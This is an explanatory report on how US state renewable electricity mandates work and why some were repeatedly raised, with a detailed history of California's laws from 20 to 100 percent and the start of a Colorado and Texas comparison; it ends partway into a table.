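# State renewable electricity mandates, and whether frontier AI laws could tighten the same way

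## What a renewable portfolio standard is and how targets can rise

A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) requires electricity suppliers to obtain a minimum share of their power from eligible renewable sources, such as wind and solar, by set dates. The United States has no federal RPS. States began to write their own in the 1990s, and many later raised the required share, in some cases from about 20 percent to 100 percent. Others stopped at an early target, froze it or repealed it.

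California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, which place safety or disclosure duties on developers of the most capable general AI models. How likely these laws are to tighten as renewable targets did depends partly on why the targets rose, and scholars disagree about that.

### How a standard works

A legislature that writes an RPS must decide how large the renewable share is, when suppliers must reach it, which suppliers it covers and which sources count. The text can be very short. Montana's main provision, quoted in Davies's law review article *State Renewable Portfolio Standards* (2011–12), is a single sentence that required each public utility and competitive supplier to procure at least 10 percent of its retail sales from eligible sources from 2010 to 2014.

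The laws differ in which electricity sales they cover and which energy sources qualify. Maryland applied its standard to all retail sales, while Washington covered only utilities with more than 25,000 customers. Illinois excluded ocean and geothermal energy. Ohio and West Virginia counted some nonrenewable sources, such as coal plants with carbon capture.

Most standards contain a schedule of rising yearly targets. Massachusetts, for example, started with 1 percent from new renewable plants in 2003 and added half a percentage point a year until 2009. After that, the law added a full point every year, with no end date unless the state's energy agency set one. Scheduled increases like these take effect without a change in the law, but a ratchet, in which lawmakers tighten a rule repeatedly and seldom loosen it, requires a legislature or regulator to replace the old schedule with a steeper one.

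Suppliers use renewable energy certificates (RECs) to prove compliance. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces, roughly what an American home uses in a month, and can sell the certificate separately from the power. Suppliers retire the certificates they count toward their obligation, which permanently removes them from circulation. In principle, a supplier can meet its whole obligation by buying certificates, without building anything.

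### One supplier's compliance year

A supplier that sells 1,000,000 megawatt-hours in a year with a 30 percent target owes 300,000 certificates. Current targets in most states are between 10 and 40 percent of retail sales, according to *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026), the annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab).

The state also has a solar carve-out, a part of the target that only solar power can meet. It equals 2 percent of sales, so 20,000 of the 300,000 certificates must come from solar power. For years solar power cost more than wind, and its advocates pressed for carve-outs because a rule that treated all sources alike would have favoured the cheaper ones.

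The supplier gets 150,000 certificates through a contract with a wind farm and uses 20,000 surplus certificates it banked the year before, as the state allows. It buys 80,000 more on the regional market at $40 each, close to the recent New England price, and 20,000 solar certificates at $60. It can find no seller below $50 for the last 30,000 megawatt-hours, so it makes an alternative compliance payment (ACP), a fee that the state accepts in place of certificates and has set at $50 per megawatt-hour.

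| How the supplier complies | Megawatt-hours | Price each | Cost this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind contract | 150,000 | Part of the contract | None extra |
| Banked certificates | 20,000 | Paid last year | None extra |
| Certificates bought on the market | 80,000 | $40 | $3.2 million |
| Solar certificates | 20,000 | $60 | $1.2 million |
| Alternative compliance payment | 30,000 | $50 | $1.5 million |
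| Total | 300,000 | | $5.9 million |

The $5.9 million comes to about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour across all the supplier's sales, on top of the cost of the wind contract. If the target rises to 32 percent the next year and sales stay flat, the supplier will owe 320,000 certificates and start the year with none banked.

The payment in effect caps the certificate price, since no supplier will buy a certificate for $70 when it can meet the same obligation by paying $50. If the cap is low, a state can miss a high target because suppliers pay instead of buying certificates. Barbose attributes large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland to payments set below those of other states in the region. One state's policy can also affect certificate prices in others. In PJM, the Mid-Atlantic grid region, prices fell by about $10 during 2025 to around $25, partly because New Jersey froze its target. At that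 price, the supplier's 80,000 market certificates would have cost $2 million instead of $3.2 million.

Suppliers can also comply with less renewable electricity than the target requires. *Evaluation of the Stringency and Design of RPSs* (Carley, Zirogiannis and colleagues, 2018) lists credit multipliers, which let one megawatt-hour from a favoured source count as more than one, and cost caps, which excuse suppliers once spending passes a set share of rates or revenues.

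### Renewable or clean, standard or goal

A clean electricity standard (CES) works like an RPS but has a wider list of eligible sources, usually including nuclear power and large hydropower. Most states with a CES keep an RPS beneath it. In Minnesota, according to the map in DSIRE's *Renewable & Clean Energy Standards* (2026), the state's investor-owned utilities face a 55 percent renewable target for 2035, and a 100 percent clean target follows in 2040. Rhode Island's target is 100 percent renewable by 2033. (DSIRE is the Database of State Incentives for Renewables & Efficiency.)

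A 100 percent clean target can require much less new supply than a 100 percent renewable target. Suppose a state gets 40 percent of its power from nuclear plants, 15 percent from wind and solar, and 45 percent from gas. To become 100 percent clean, it has to replace only the gas, or 45 points of supply. To become 100 percent renewable, it has to replace the nuclear output too, for a total of 85 points. Nationally, Barbose estimates that existing plants, mostly nuclear and large hydro, could meet roughly half of the growth in demand created by CES targets. Growth in RPS demand requires a nearly equal amount of new eligible supply.

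A renewables-only standard is not necessarily better climate policy than a clean electricity standard. *Reconsidering the Renewable Bias in Energy Portfolio Standards* (Wise, Righetti and Koski, 2025) argues that cutting emissions requires advanced nuclear power and carbon capture at scale, and a renewables-only standard credits neither. But anyone tracking how targets rose has to distinguish the two, because a state that moves from 50 percent renewable to 100 percent clean has not doubled its demand for renewable power.

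A supplier that misses a voluntary goal owes nothing. Illinois began with such a goal in 2005, relying on utilities' voluntary commitments. Published counts of "RPS states" vary a good deal because some, such as Davies's count of 37, include voluntary goals, while Berkeley Lab counts only binding standards. Even a binding CES may prove looser than an RPS in practice. Most CES targets have not yet taken effect, so there is little record of how states enforce them.

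### Origins

Iowa usually gets credit for the first standard, though the date depends on what counts as a standard. The US Energy Information Administration's guide *Renewable energy explained Portfolio standards* gives 1983. Davies examined the statutes and found that the 1983 law only allowed the state's utilities board to order purchases of renewable power. A 105-megawatt ceiling on what the board could order came in the early 1990s, and the board reinterpreted it as a requirement in 1997, after legal challenges.

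The modern design, a percentage obligation with tradable certificates, came out of California's debate over opening its electricity market to competition. In 1995 the state's utility regulator adopted a "minimum renewables purchase requirement", an approach championed by the American Wind Energy Association and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The legislature rejected the requirement in 1996 and funded renewables through a charge on electricity bills instead, according to Prasad and Munch's *State-Level Renewable Electricity Policies and Reductions in Carbon Emissions*. California did not enact a renewable portfolio standard until 2002.

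Other states moved sooner. *Race to the Top* (Rabe, 2006) lists enactments in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Nevada in 1997, then Connecticut, Maine, Texas and Wisconsin in 1999. Several of these laws were small. Minnesota's applied to one company, Xcel, and Wisconsin's called for 2.2 percent by 2011. In Massachusetts and Texas, the standard was part of a larger bill to restructure the electricity market. By mid-2006 the list included 22 states, 16 of which had Republican governors at enactment, so Democratic control alone does not explain early adoption.

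### The position in 2026

Barbose's June 2026 survey counts 27 states plus the District of Columbia with an RPS. Sixteen RPS policies have final targets of at least 50 percent of retail sales, and four of those reach 100 percent. Sixteen states have a CES, most of them alongside an RPS. DSIRE's May 2026 map also shows 27 states with an RPS, but it lists 13 clean energy standards and six clean energy goals. The counts differ partly because of how policies are classified. Barbose treats limits on power-sector emissions in four states as a form of CES and excludes targets that rest only on a governor's order.

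Some RPS states have older programmes with final targets of about 15 to 25 percent, which came due between 2015 and 2025. Many others aim for 50 percent or more by 2030 to 2035, and some aim as high but by 2040 or 2050. Targets have therefore risen, but not in every state with a standard.

The number of states with a standard has fallen. Berkeley Lab counted 29 in July 2024, and its *State Electricity Resource Standards* (2025) counted 28; Arizona's repeal then brought the figure to 27. Since January 2025, states have enacted 16 of 187 bills on these policies. Barbose classes six recent legislative or regulatory actions as major, and four of them were cutbacks. Arizona repealed its standard, Connecticut cut its main renewable requirement, North Carolina dropped an interim clean energy target for 2030, and New York removed the economy-wide emissions targets on which its standards are based.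 In the other two, Maine extended its targets to 2040 and Virginia enlarged a carve-out for small generators.

### Measuring how strict a target is

A final percentage is a poor guide to stringency, meaning how much a rule demands beyond what would happen anyway. Sanya Carley and Chris Miller, two policy scholars, proposed a score in 2012 that at least corrects for time and coverage:

**Stringency = (final share − starting share) ÷ years × share of supply covered**

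A standard that adds 25 percentage points over 12 years and covers 90 percent of the state's electricity supply scores 25 ÷ 12 × 90, or about 188. Spreading the same rise over 24 years halves the score to 94. If the standard keeps the 12-year schedule but exempts municipal utilities and cooperatives, reducing coverage to 50 percent, it scores 104.

The increase a standard requires depends on how the starting share is measured. Carley, Zirogiannis and colleagues use the percentage the law required in the policy's first year. Berry, Laird and Stefes (2015), in *Driving Energy*, use the share of renewable power a state already had, excluding hydropower. By that measure, two standards, Massachusetts's of 2002 and Minnesota's of 2009, required no increase because the states had already met them at passage. Connecticut's 2007 standard had the largest gap in their data, with a target of 27 percent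 and an existing share of 2.2 percent. The average gap was 12.5 percentage points.

Neither approach accounts for a low compliance payment or a generous multiplier. A fixed starting share also can't show how much renewable power developers would have built without the law, and that amount has grown. Barbose finds that non-hydro renewable generation rose by 836 terawatt-hours between 2000 and 2025, while RPS and CES policies together required a rise of 332 terawatt-hours. A rule can therefore become less demanding even as the legislature raises its percentage, if the amount developers would build anyway grows faster than the requirement.

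### Four explanations of repeated tightening

In 2006, Rabe gave the best-known account of the pattern. Early laws had required about 2 percent, but by then New York had set a target of 25 percent for 2013 and California 33 percent for 2020. He compared this to a "race-to-the-top" among the states. The stronger form of the idea is competitive ratcheting, in which states respond to one another by matching or exceeding each other's requirements.

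Davies gives an example of two states that compete for the same industry through stricter pollution standards. A stricter standard draws $75 worth of industry away from a state that does not follow, yields $5 of environmental benefit and costs $4. A state that tightens alone gains $76, and the other loses $75. If both tighten, the industry stays put and each gains $1. Each state therefore does better by tightening, whatever the other does. If the standard costs $50 instead of $4, tightening is still the better choice for each state, but both end up $45 worse off than if neither had tightened. A race to strictness can therefore be good or bad for the states in it.

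If competition between states drove renewable targets, nearly every state should have adopted one, targets should have converged at high levels, states should have raised theirs after rivals did, and hardly any state should have weakened its law, since developers value predictability. There is reason to doubt that competition was the cause, because an RPS guarantees demand for renewable power but doesn't make it cheaper to build in the state. Where certificates trade freely, a plant in another state can meet that demand. Rabe also reported only modest interaction between neighbouring states when they designed their standards, which is hard to reconcile with his "race to the top" metaphor.

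States may also influence one another without competing. Policy diffusion, the spread of a policy between jurisdictions, can work through learning, when officials see that a neighbour met its target cheaply, or through imitation. A state that learns or copies loses nothing by being second, so it has little reason to outbid the leader. One would expect states that are close in geography or politics to choose similar designs, and a costly programme in one state to make others hesitate. In *Adoption, reinvention and amendment of renewable portfolio standards in the American states*, Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller (2016) expected neighbours to matter most when a state first adopts a standard, ideological peers to matter when it chooses the design, and internal factors to drive later amendments. Since a ratchet consists of amendments, other states would then play only a minor part in it.

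The third candidate, policy feedback, is the effect of an enacted policy on later politics. A modest first standard brings wind and solar companies into the state, and those companies then lobby for a higher one. Rabe observed early on that renewable developers in numerous states had become more visible and influential in RPS debates than environmental groups. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) builds a general theory of "policy sequencing" on the same idea. In a "ratcheting-up sequence", policy at one stage changes conditions so that a barrier to stricter policy weakens or disappears at the next. The barriers the paper discusses are cost, the resistance of established interests, weak institutions, and free riding by other jurisdictions.

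If this account is right, targets should rise after local construction, with support from local firms, and neighbouring states' policies should have little effect. Feedback can also weaken a policy that creates more opponents than supporters, for instance by raising customers' bills. Pahle and colleagues say that proving a sequencing claim requires identifying the barrier, explaining how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and showing that stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard to do rigorously.

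A simpler explanation is that wind turbines, solar panels and batteries became cheaper, so a given target cost less to meet and legislators raised it. If so, increases should cluster in the years after prices fell, happen in many states at once, and often occur where suppliers were already ahead of schedule. Renewable power should also have grown in states without a standard. The percentages could then have risen steeply with little change in how hard they were to meet.

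Costs and feedback are hard to separate because policy itself helped bring costs down. Legal Planet's *Step by Step* (2024) calls the combination a "green spiral", political scientist Nina Kelsey's term, in which support for clean energy builds an industry and lowers its costs, and both make the next, stricter policy easier to pass. States that never acquired much of a renewable industry are the most useful cases for telling the two apart, since a rise in their targets would more likely reflect cheaper panels and turbines than feedback from local firms.

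## California's path from 20 percent to 100 percent

California enacted six laws on renewable and clean electricity between 2002 and 2022. The first set a target of 20 percent by 2017, and the fifth set one of 100 percent by 2045. Between those two laws, utilities fell behind schedule, a governor who had endorsed a 33 percent standard vetoed it, and the large utilities changed sides more than once.

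Scholars of policy sequencing take much of their evidence from California. If they are right, each law should have removed some obstacle to the next.

### 2002: a 20 percent target with a limit on cost

Governor Gray Davis signed the first law, SB 1078, in September 2002. It required electricity sellers to raise their renewable share by at least one percentage point a year until they reached 20 percent, with a deadline of 2017. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR) described the standard as the most stringent in the country at the time. Renewables already supplied about 10 percent of the state's electricity. A seller that started at 10 percent and added a point a year would reach 20 percent in about 2012, so the 2017 deadline mattered only to sellers that started well below the average.

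The vote split largely along party lines. The Senate approved SB 1078 by 24 to 11 with no Republican votes, and the Assembly approved it by 55 to 23 with seven Republican votes, according to the bill file *Renewable Energy*. BuildingGreen's *CA Calls for 20% Renewable Energy by 2017* (2002) reported that environmentalists praised the law, but most renewable energy companies criticised it as ambiguous and complex.

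The mandate limited what utilities had to spend on renewable power. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, was to set a benchmark price for power. If a wind farm bid more than the benchmark, a fund paid the difference, using money from a charge on customers' bills. Ecology Center's *Hope for Renewables* (2002) put the fund at $135 million. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2005) explained that utilities did not have to buy any more renewable power when the money ran out.

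If the benchmark was $50 per megawatt-hour and wind farms bid $60, the fund would pay the $10 difference, so $135 million would cover 13.5 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly 5 percent of what California uses. If they bid $80, it would cover only 4.5 million. The 20 percent target therefore depended partly on the price of renewable power staying close to that of conventional power.

The law made other concessions. A supplier that fell short in one year had three more years to make up the difference. Utilities owned by cities and other local governments, including those of Los Angeles and Sacramento, could set their own standards.

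The CPUC was slow to put the law into effect. It had six months to adopt rules on market prices, bid ranking and standard contract terms. Sixteen months later the rules were still pending, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2004), and the CPUC was approving contracts case by case.

### 2006: the same target, seven years sooner

Officials began pushing for stricter targets before those rules existed. The state's energy agencies pledged to reach 20 percent by 2010, and Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican who replaced Davis in 2003, endorsed that deadline. By August 2004 he had also proposed a goal of 33 percent by 2020.

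A bill to write the 2010 date into law passed the Senate 22 to 10 and the Assembly 55 to 24 that year, but did not take effect. SB 107 succeeded in 2006. It passed the Senate 25 to 14 in May 2005 and the Assembly 51 to 28 in August 2006.

All three large investor-owned utilities opposed the bill: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and Sempra Energy, the parent of San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). So did the power companies Calpine and Constellation NewEnergy. Supporters included the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a ratepayer group, and Independent Energy Producers, a trade group for generators. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2006) lists these positions as of May 2005, so some groups may have changed positions before the final vote.

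The new deadline affected the three utilities very differently. The table shows when each would have reached 20 percent under the old rule of one percentage point a year, and the pace each needed under SB 107, both counting from 2005.

| Utility | Renewable share quoted in 2005 | Reaches 20 percent under the 2002 law | Yearly rise needed to reach 20 percent by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Edison | 18 percent | 2007 | 0.4 points |
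| PG&E | 13 percent | 2012 | 1.4 points |
| SDG&E | 5.5 percent | 2017, the legal deadline | 2.9 points |

On these figures, the earlier deadline added nothing to what the 2002 law already required of Edison. PG&E had two fewer years to comply, and only SDG&E lost the full seven. The CPUC believed it could impose the earlier deadline without a new law.

SDG&E also lacked transmission lines to bring in new renewable power. SB 107 allowed for this by letting a utility take delivery anywhere in California and swap the power with another utility. If transmission was still insufficient, the CPUC could excuse a shortfall, provided it found that the utility had made all reasonable efforts.

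Progress was still poor. In 2007 renewables supplied 12 percent of California's electricity, according to a February 2009 article on the *News Room* page of Senator Joe Simitian, a Democrat and an author of SB 107 and the later 33 percent bills. Akin Gump's *California Governor Signs Executive Order Expanding State's Renewable Energy Goals* (2008) reported that by November 2008 the utilities were not on track to meet their 2010 target, and that regulators mainly blamed missing transmission lines and slow permits. The CPUC had approved utility contracts for more than 6,300 megawatts, but many of the plants faced problems with transmission, financing, sites or equipment.

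### 2007 to 2011: the fight over 33 percent

Senator Joe Simitian's first bill for 33 percent by 2020 failed in the 2007–08 session. In November 2008, voters rejected Proposition 7, which would have required 50 percent by 2025. Later that month, Governor Schwarzenegger set the 33 percent target himself in *Executive Order S-14-08* (2008), which directed state agencies to pursue it and to cut permitting times by at least half in designated renewable energy zones. But the order created no rights enforceable in court. State law also barred the CPUC from ordering a utility to go beyond 20 percent, according to the *SB 2X* page from Simitian's office.

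Simitian tried again with SB 14. The bill would have required 20 percent by 2013, three years later than existing law, then 25 percent by 2016 and 33 percent by 2020. It passed the Assembly 49 to 28 and then the Senate 22 to 13 in September 2009 (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History*, 2010). Schwarzenegger vetoed it a month later.

The dispute was mostly about where the plants would be. The bills barred utilities from meeting more than 30 percent of their obligation with credits from out-of-state wind and solar projects. Unions and ratepayer advocates wanted the limit so that the construction jobs would be in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Schwarzenegger orders boost in renewable energy*. The Imperial and Modesto irrigation districts, which run local utilities, objected that the legislation would disqualify out-of-state plants they already had under contract.

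Independent Energy Producers, whose members supplied 80 percent of the state's renewable power, had backed SB 107 but opposed this bill. Governor Schwarzenegger's communications director called the bills "protectionist schemes" (Washington Examiner, *Calif. gov to veto renewable energy bills*). Schwarzenegger said in his veto message for a companion bill that he supported the target, but that the package added permitting hurdles in California and limited cheaper power from other western states (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2009).

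In September 2009 he had already directed the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, to write a rule setting the same 33 percent requirement under AB 32, the state's 2006 climate law. Simitian replied that a later governor could overturn such a rule. Simitian tried again to pass a bill in 2010, but the session ended before a final vote, according to Stoel Rives' *Renewable Energy Law Alert*. The Air Resources Board adopted its own standard that September.

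Jerry Brown, a Democrat, became governor in January 2011 and signed SBX1-2 in April. The bill set the same schedule Schwarzenegger had vetoed, requiring 20 percent through 2013, 25 percent by 2016 and 33 percent by 2020. City-owned utilities now had to comply too. The bill file *California Renewable Energy Resources Act (SB X 1-2)* records votes of 26 to 11 in the Senate and 55 to 19 in the Assembly, with seven Republicans in favour across the two houses.

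The main lobbies had moved a good deal since 2005, and not all in the same direction.

| Organisation | SB 107 (list from 2005) | SB 14 (vetoed 2009) | SBX1-2 (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Opposed | Supported | Opposed unless amended |
| Southern California Edison | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| Sempra or its subsidiary SDG&E | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Independent Energy Producers | Supported | Opposed | Supported |
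| TURN (ratepayers) | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The 2009 positions come from the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2009). It also lists unions of electrical, construction and sheet metal workers as supporters, and manufacturers and farm groups as opponents. Manufacturers also opposed the 2011 bill, as did retailers, food processors and the oil industry's western trade association.

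Etopia News' *California's investor-owned utilities support and oppose Senator Simitian's 33% RPS by 2020* (2011) reprinted statements in which the utilities explained their positions. Edison liked the bill's cost containment, flexible compliance, access to broad markets and equal rules for all suppliers. PG&E endorsed a 33 percent target but wanted stronger cost protections. It asked to save surplus power from in-state contracts for later years, to buy more from plants that did not deliver directly into California, and to follow the Air Resources Board's timetable.

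PG&E's last request helps explain why none of the big utilities fought the 33 percent requirement. A 33 percent rule was already in place when the bill came up, and Edison expected the new law to replace it, so utilities were choosing between two versions of the same requirement. The legislature's version let investor-owned utilities build and own plants equal to 8.25 percent of their projected 2020 sales, according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature (2011). This benefited them because utilities generally earn a regulated return on plants they own, but not on power they buy.

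### 2015 to 2022: 50 percent, then 100

The next increase came more easily. SB 350, which Brown signed in October 2015, required 50 percent by 2030, with interim targets of 40 percent in 2024 and 45 percent in 2027. Its author, Senate leader Kevin de León, had also wanted to halve petroleum use in vehicles by 2030, but he dropped that part after the oil industry campaigned against it and kept the renewable target unchanged. The law also directed the CPUC to consider utility programmes for electric vehicle charging, which offered the utilities a new line of business.

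De León's 100 percent bill, SB 100, passed the Senate in 2017 but did not reach a vote on the Assembly floor that year. It became law in September 2018, three years after Hawaii's 100 percent law. By then the large utilities had met or nearly met the 33 percent target for 2020, and SDG&E, which had started with the lowest share, had exceeded it by the most. In 2008, by contrast, Schwarzenegger raised the target when utilities were about to miss the existing one.

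SB 100 raised the RPS to 60 percent by 2030, with steps of 44 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2027, and every supplier must comply. It also set a state policy of supplying 100 percent of retail sales from renewable and "zero-carbon" sources by 2045. State agencies must plan for the 2045 goal, but unlike the RPS, it does not set a yearly quota for each supplier.

The 2045 target is looser than 100 percent renewable, which is how the Pew Charitable Trusts described it when Brown signed the bill. California's RPS leaves out nuclear power and generally excludes hydropower plants larger than 30 megawatts, while the 2045 target can count both. The target also applies to electricity sold to customers, which is less than the amount generated because some is lost in transmission and storage.

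In 2022, SB 1020 added interim targets of 90 percent clean electricity by 2035 and 95 percent by 2040. It also moved the 100 percent deadline for electricity bought for state agencies from 2045 to 2035. The deadline for everyone else stayed at 2045.

### How much faster suppliers had to move

The table applies Carley and Miller's stringency formula to the first five laws. City-owned and other public utilities sell roughly a quarter of California's power, so estimated coverage rises from 75 to 100 percent in 2011.

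| Law | Start used | Target | Points a year | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1078 (2002) | 10 percent in 2002, statewide | 20 percent in 2017 | 0.7 | 75 percent | 50 |
| SB 107 (2006) | 13 percent in 2005, PG&E | 20 percent in 2010 | 1.4 | 75 percent | 105 |
| SBX1-2 (2011) | 20 percent in 2010, legal target | 33 percent in 2020 | 1.3 | 100 percent | 130 |
| SB 350 (2015) | 33 percent in 2020, legal target | 50 percent in 2030 | 1.7 | 100 percent | 170 |
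| SB 100 (2018) | 33 percent in 2020, legal target | 60 percent in 2030 | 2.7 | 100 percent | 270 |

The pace rose unevenly. SB 107 doubled the score by shortening the schedule, without changing the percentage. SBX1-2 raised the target by 13 points but required about the same yearly increase as PG&E had faced under SB 107. It scored higher because it covered the public utilities. SB 350 was the first to clearly exceed the 2006 pace, and SB 100 produced the largest jump by adding 10 points without moving the 2030 deadline.

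The starting shares affect these results. For Edison, the SB 107 score would be 30 instead of 105, and for SDG&E it would be about 218. If suppliers reached 20 percent only in 2013, as SBX1-2 allowed, they would have had seven years to add 13 points, and the score for that law would be 186. The 2002 score is too low for suppliers near the state average, since the law required them to add a full point every year.

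After 2030 the formula needs a new starting share because more sources count. A supplier with 60 percent renewable power in 2030 and another 15 percent from nuclear and large hydropower is 75 percent clean, so it needs 15 more points to reach 90 percent in 2035, or 3 points a year. A supplier with the same renewable share but no nuclear or large hydropower would need 30 points, or 6 a year. From 2035 to 2045 both would have to add only 1 point a year. SB 1020 kept the final deadline but put most of the required increase before 2035, although the last few points may be the most expensive.

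### What happened to prices

Cheaper equipment is the simplest alternative to a political explanation, and the timing fits some of the laws better than others. Pahle and colleagues report that the median installed price of large solar plants in the United States fell by almost 60 percent between 2007–09 and 2015, to $2.70 per watt. California's median was about the same. The average cost of wind projects fell by about 27 percent from a peak in 2009–10, to $1.69 per watt. These figures are only a rough guide to what utilities pay under contracts, which also depends on financing, tax credits and how much a site produces.

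The 50 and 60 percent laws came after most of that fall, but the push for 33 percent came before it. By 2004, Schwarzenegger had proposed the 33 percent target, and the legislature first approved it in 2009, when wind projects were close to their most expensive.

Official cost estimates did not become more encouraging in those years either. A 2005 report for the CPUC found that a 33 percent standard would cost customers a little in its first decade and save them money over 20 years. In 2009 the CPUC estimated that meeting the target would require $115 billion in infrastructure investment and raise spending on electricity by 7.1 percent, though lower demand forecasts later made those figures look too high. Lawmakers may have expected prices to fall, but they committed to 33 percent before most of the savings arrived.

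### What the sequencing theory says about California

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018), the published version of their working paper, uses California and Germany as examples. In its model, the tightest barrier limits how strict a policy can be. Suppose voters would accept the cost of a 40 percent renewable standard, but permits and power lines allow only 25 percent. Cheaper solar panels would not allow a higher target until the state eased those constraints. The target could then rise to 40 percent, where cost would become the limit.

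The working paper suggests a way round each of its four barriers:

- **Cost.** Early support for a technology gives manufacturers and developers a market in which to learn, and prices fall. Governments can also make rules more flexible over time so that suppliers find cheaper ways to comply.
- **Opposition.** A policy can concentrate its benefits on firms that will then defend it, and it can exempt or compensate its strongest opponents.
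- **Weak institutions.** A government can begin with agencies that already have the expertise, and later turn their rules into law, which is harder to undo.
- **Free riding.** A state that acts alone pays the costs while others share the benefit. It can form coalitions with other governments, or rely on trade to spread the technology, as when California's demand supports wind and solar plants in neighbouring states.

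Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, describe a similar path in California and the European Union, where early policies built economic interest groups and made technology cheaper. They are more worried about the strategy's drawbacks. Firms may collect more support than they need and then defend a policy after better ones become available. Jonas Meckling is an author of both articles, so they are not independent evidence.

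### How well the theory fits

The best evidence for sequencing is the change in who lobbied. In 2002 most renewable companies were critical of the law. The 2005 list of supporters for SB 107 included only one generators' group, Independent Energy Producers, and no wind or solar companies. The 2009 list had two solar companies and two trade groups for wind and solar. By 2011 more than 20 renewable energy companies and trade groups supported SBX1-2, including First Solar, SunPower, Vestas and Power Company of Wyoming. These lists are not equally complete, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Pahle and colleagues add that green businesses were prominent in defeating a 2010 ballot initiative against the state's climate law.

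California's treatment of city-owned utilities also fits the theory. Elkind's *How To Sequence Climate Policies For Maximum Political Gain* lists exempting powerful groups among the theory's recommendations. For nine years, California let these utilities set their own standards. The state's municipal utility association and several of its members opposed the 2009 bill that would have ended the exemption. In 2011, the association was willing to support the bill if it was amended, and a group of northern California public utilities supported it outright.

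California raised its target through executive action before writing the increase into law. The governor ordered a 33 percent target in 2008 without needing a legislative vote. The Air Resources Board adopted a rule in 2010, which the legislature then replaced with a more durable one. By 2011 the utilities had little reason to defend the old 20 percent requirement.

Other parts of the record fit the theory less well, because California often raised the target before the barrier to meeting it had weakened. Officials called for 20 percent by 2010 before the regulator had finished the rules for 20 percent by 2017. They set a target of 33 percent while a lack of transmission lines was still delaying progress toward 20 percent. The 2008 order was meant to fix the permitting problem, but it announced the higher target at the same time.

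The new industry did not visibly change votes either. SB 1078 received 72 Democratic and 7 Republican votes across both houses in 2002, and SBX1-2 received 74 and 7 in 2011. The simpler explanation for the steady majority is that Democrats controlled both houses throughout and most of them voted for every one of these bills, though keeping that majority for a much higher target may also be a sign of wider support. The two-year delay after 2009 ended when a Democratic governor replaced a Republican one, and sequencing does little to explain election results.

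Independent Energy Producers does not fit well with the idea that renewable firms push for higher targets. Its members already sold most of the state's renewable power, and in 2009 the group helped block a bill that would have raised the target because it disliked the accompanying rules. The bill also illustrates the worry that firms and workers will capture the benefits, since its supporters wanted to reserve most of the new construction for California even if power from elsewhere was cheaper.

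Some of the pressure to raise the RPS came from the state's 2006 climate law and from national politics. The Air Resources Board had concluded that California needed 33 percent renewable power to meet the law's emissions limits, so a higher RPS became one way to comply. In 2018 de León presented SB 100 partly as an answer to President Trump, saying at the signing ceremony that California would "always lead on climate change" whoever was in the White House.

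There is less evidence that California was responding to other states. The Senate's 2009 analysis lists 18 arguments from supporters of SB 14. One was about keeping California a leader in renewable energy and several were about jobs, but none mentioned another state's target. California did compete with other states for construction work, and this shaped its limits on out-of-state power. But that competition does not explain why the percentage rose, since both sides in the dispute over those limits wanted 33 percent.

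It is also hard to tell how much of the industry's growth the early laws caused. California had wind, solar and geothermal plants before it had a standard, and developers in 2009 were counting on federal stimulus money as well. Pahle and colleagues chose California and Germany because they were among the most advanced governments on climate policy. Both kept raising their targets, so these cases can't show whether places that began with similar policies sometimes stopped raising theirs.

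## Colorado and Texas: two targets met early, one raised and one left to lapse

Suppliers in Colorado and Texas met their first renewable targets years early. Colorado's legislature then doubled the state's target in 2007 and raised it again in 2010. Texas raised its target in 2005 and exceeded the new one in 2008, but never set another binding target. It repealed the standard in 2023.

### Colorado voters pass what the legislature would not

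Lola Spradley, a Republican from rural Colorado and the first woman speaker of the state House, proposed a renewable standard three times, starting in 2001. On the farm where she grew up, oil royalties had paid the property taxes when crops failed, and she thought wind turbines could do the same for other landowners. Each bill narrowly failed, according to Best's *Voters have their say* (2022).

Rick Gilliam, who campaigned for the bills at the environmental group Western Resource Advocates, told Best that rural electric cooperatives did more to stop them than Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility, which is usually blamed. The bills would not even have applied to cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers. Many cooperatives buy their power from Tri-State Generation and Transmission, the state's second-largest utility.

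In 2004 environmental groups took the proposal to the ballot as Amendment 37. It required the largest utilities to get 3 percent of their power from renewable sources in 2007 and 10 percent by 2015, and limited the cost to 50 cents a month per household. Xcel, Tri-State and utility trade groups raised $1.5 million to fight it, three times what supporters had. Gilliam later learned that Xcel had debated its position internally, and believed Tri-State had persuaded Xcel to keep a united front.

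Colorado's Amendment 37 passed with 53.6 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 37* page, after early polls had put support above 70 percent. It became the first state renewable standard enacted directly by voters. Although it was called an amendment, it was an ordinary statute, so the legislature could change it.

### Why Xcel changed sides

Xcel got a little over 1 percent of its electricity from renewable sources in 2004. Governor Bill Ritter, a Democrat who had campaigned on renewable energy, said in his *Testimony before the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming* (2007) that the company would reach 10 percent by the end of 2007, nearly eight years early. By then Xcel had joined his administration in backing a law to double the target. Ritter said the company had at first seen the standard as a burden but came to recognise it as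 an opportunity. He was promoting his own policy, but the terms of the law make his claim plausible.

One reason is that the new schedule required little of Xcel for years. The table shows the renewable share investor-owned utilities had to supply, based on the Colorado Senate Select Committee on Renewable Energy's *Report to the Colorado Senate* (2007) and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 10-1001* (2010).

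| Years | Amendment 37 (2004) | 2007 law | 2010 law |
|---|---|---|---|
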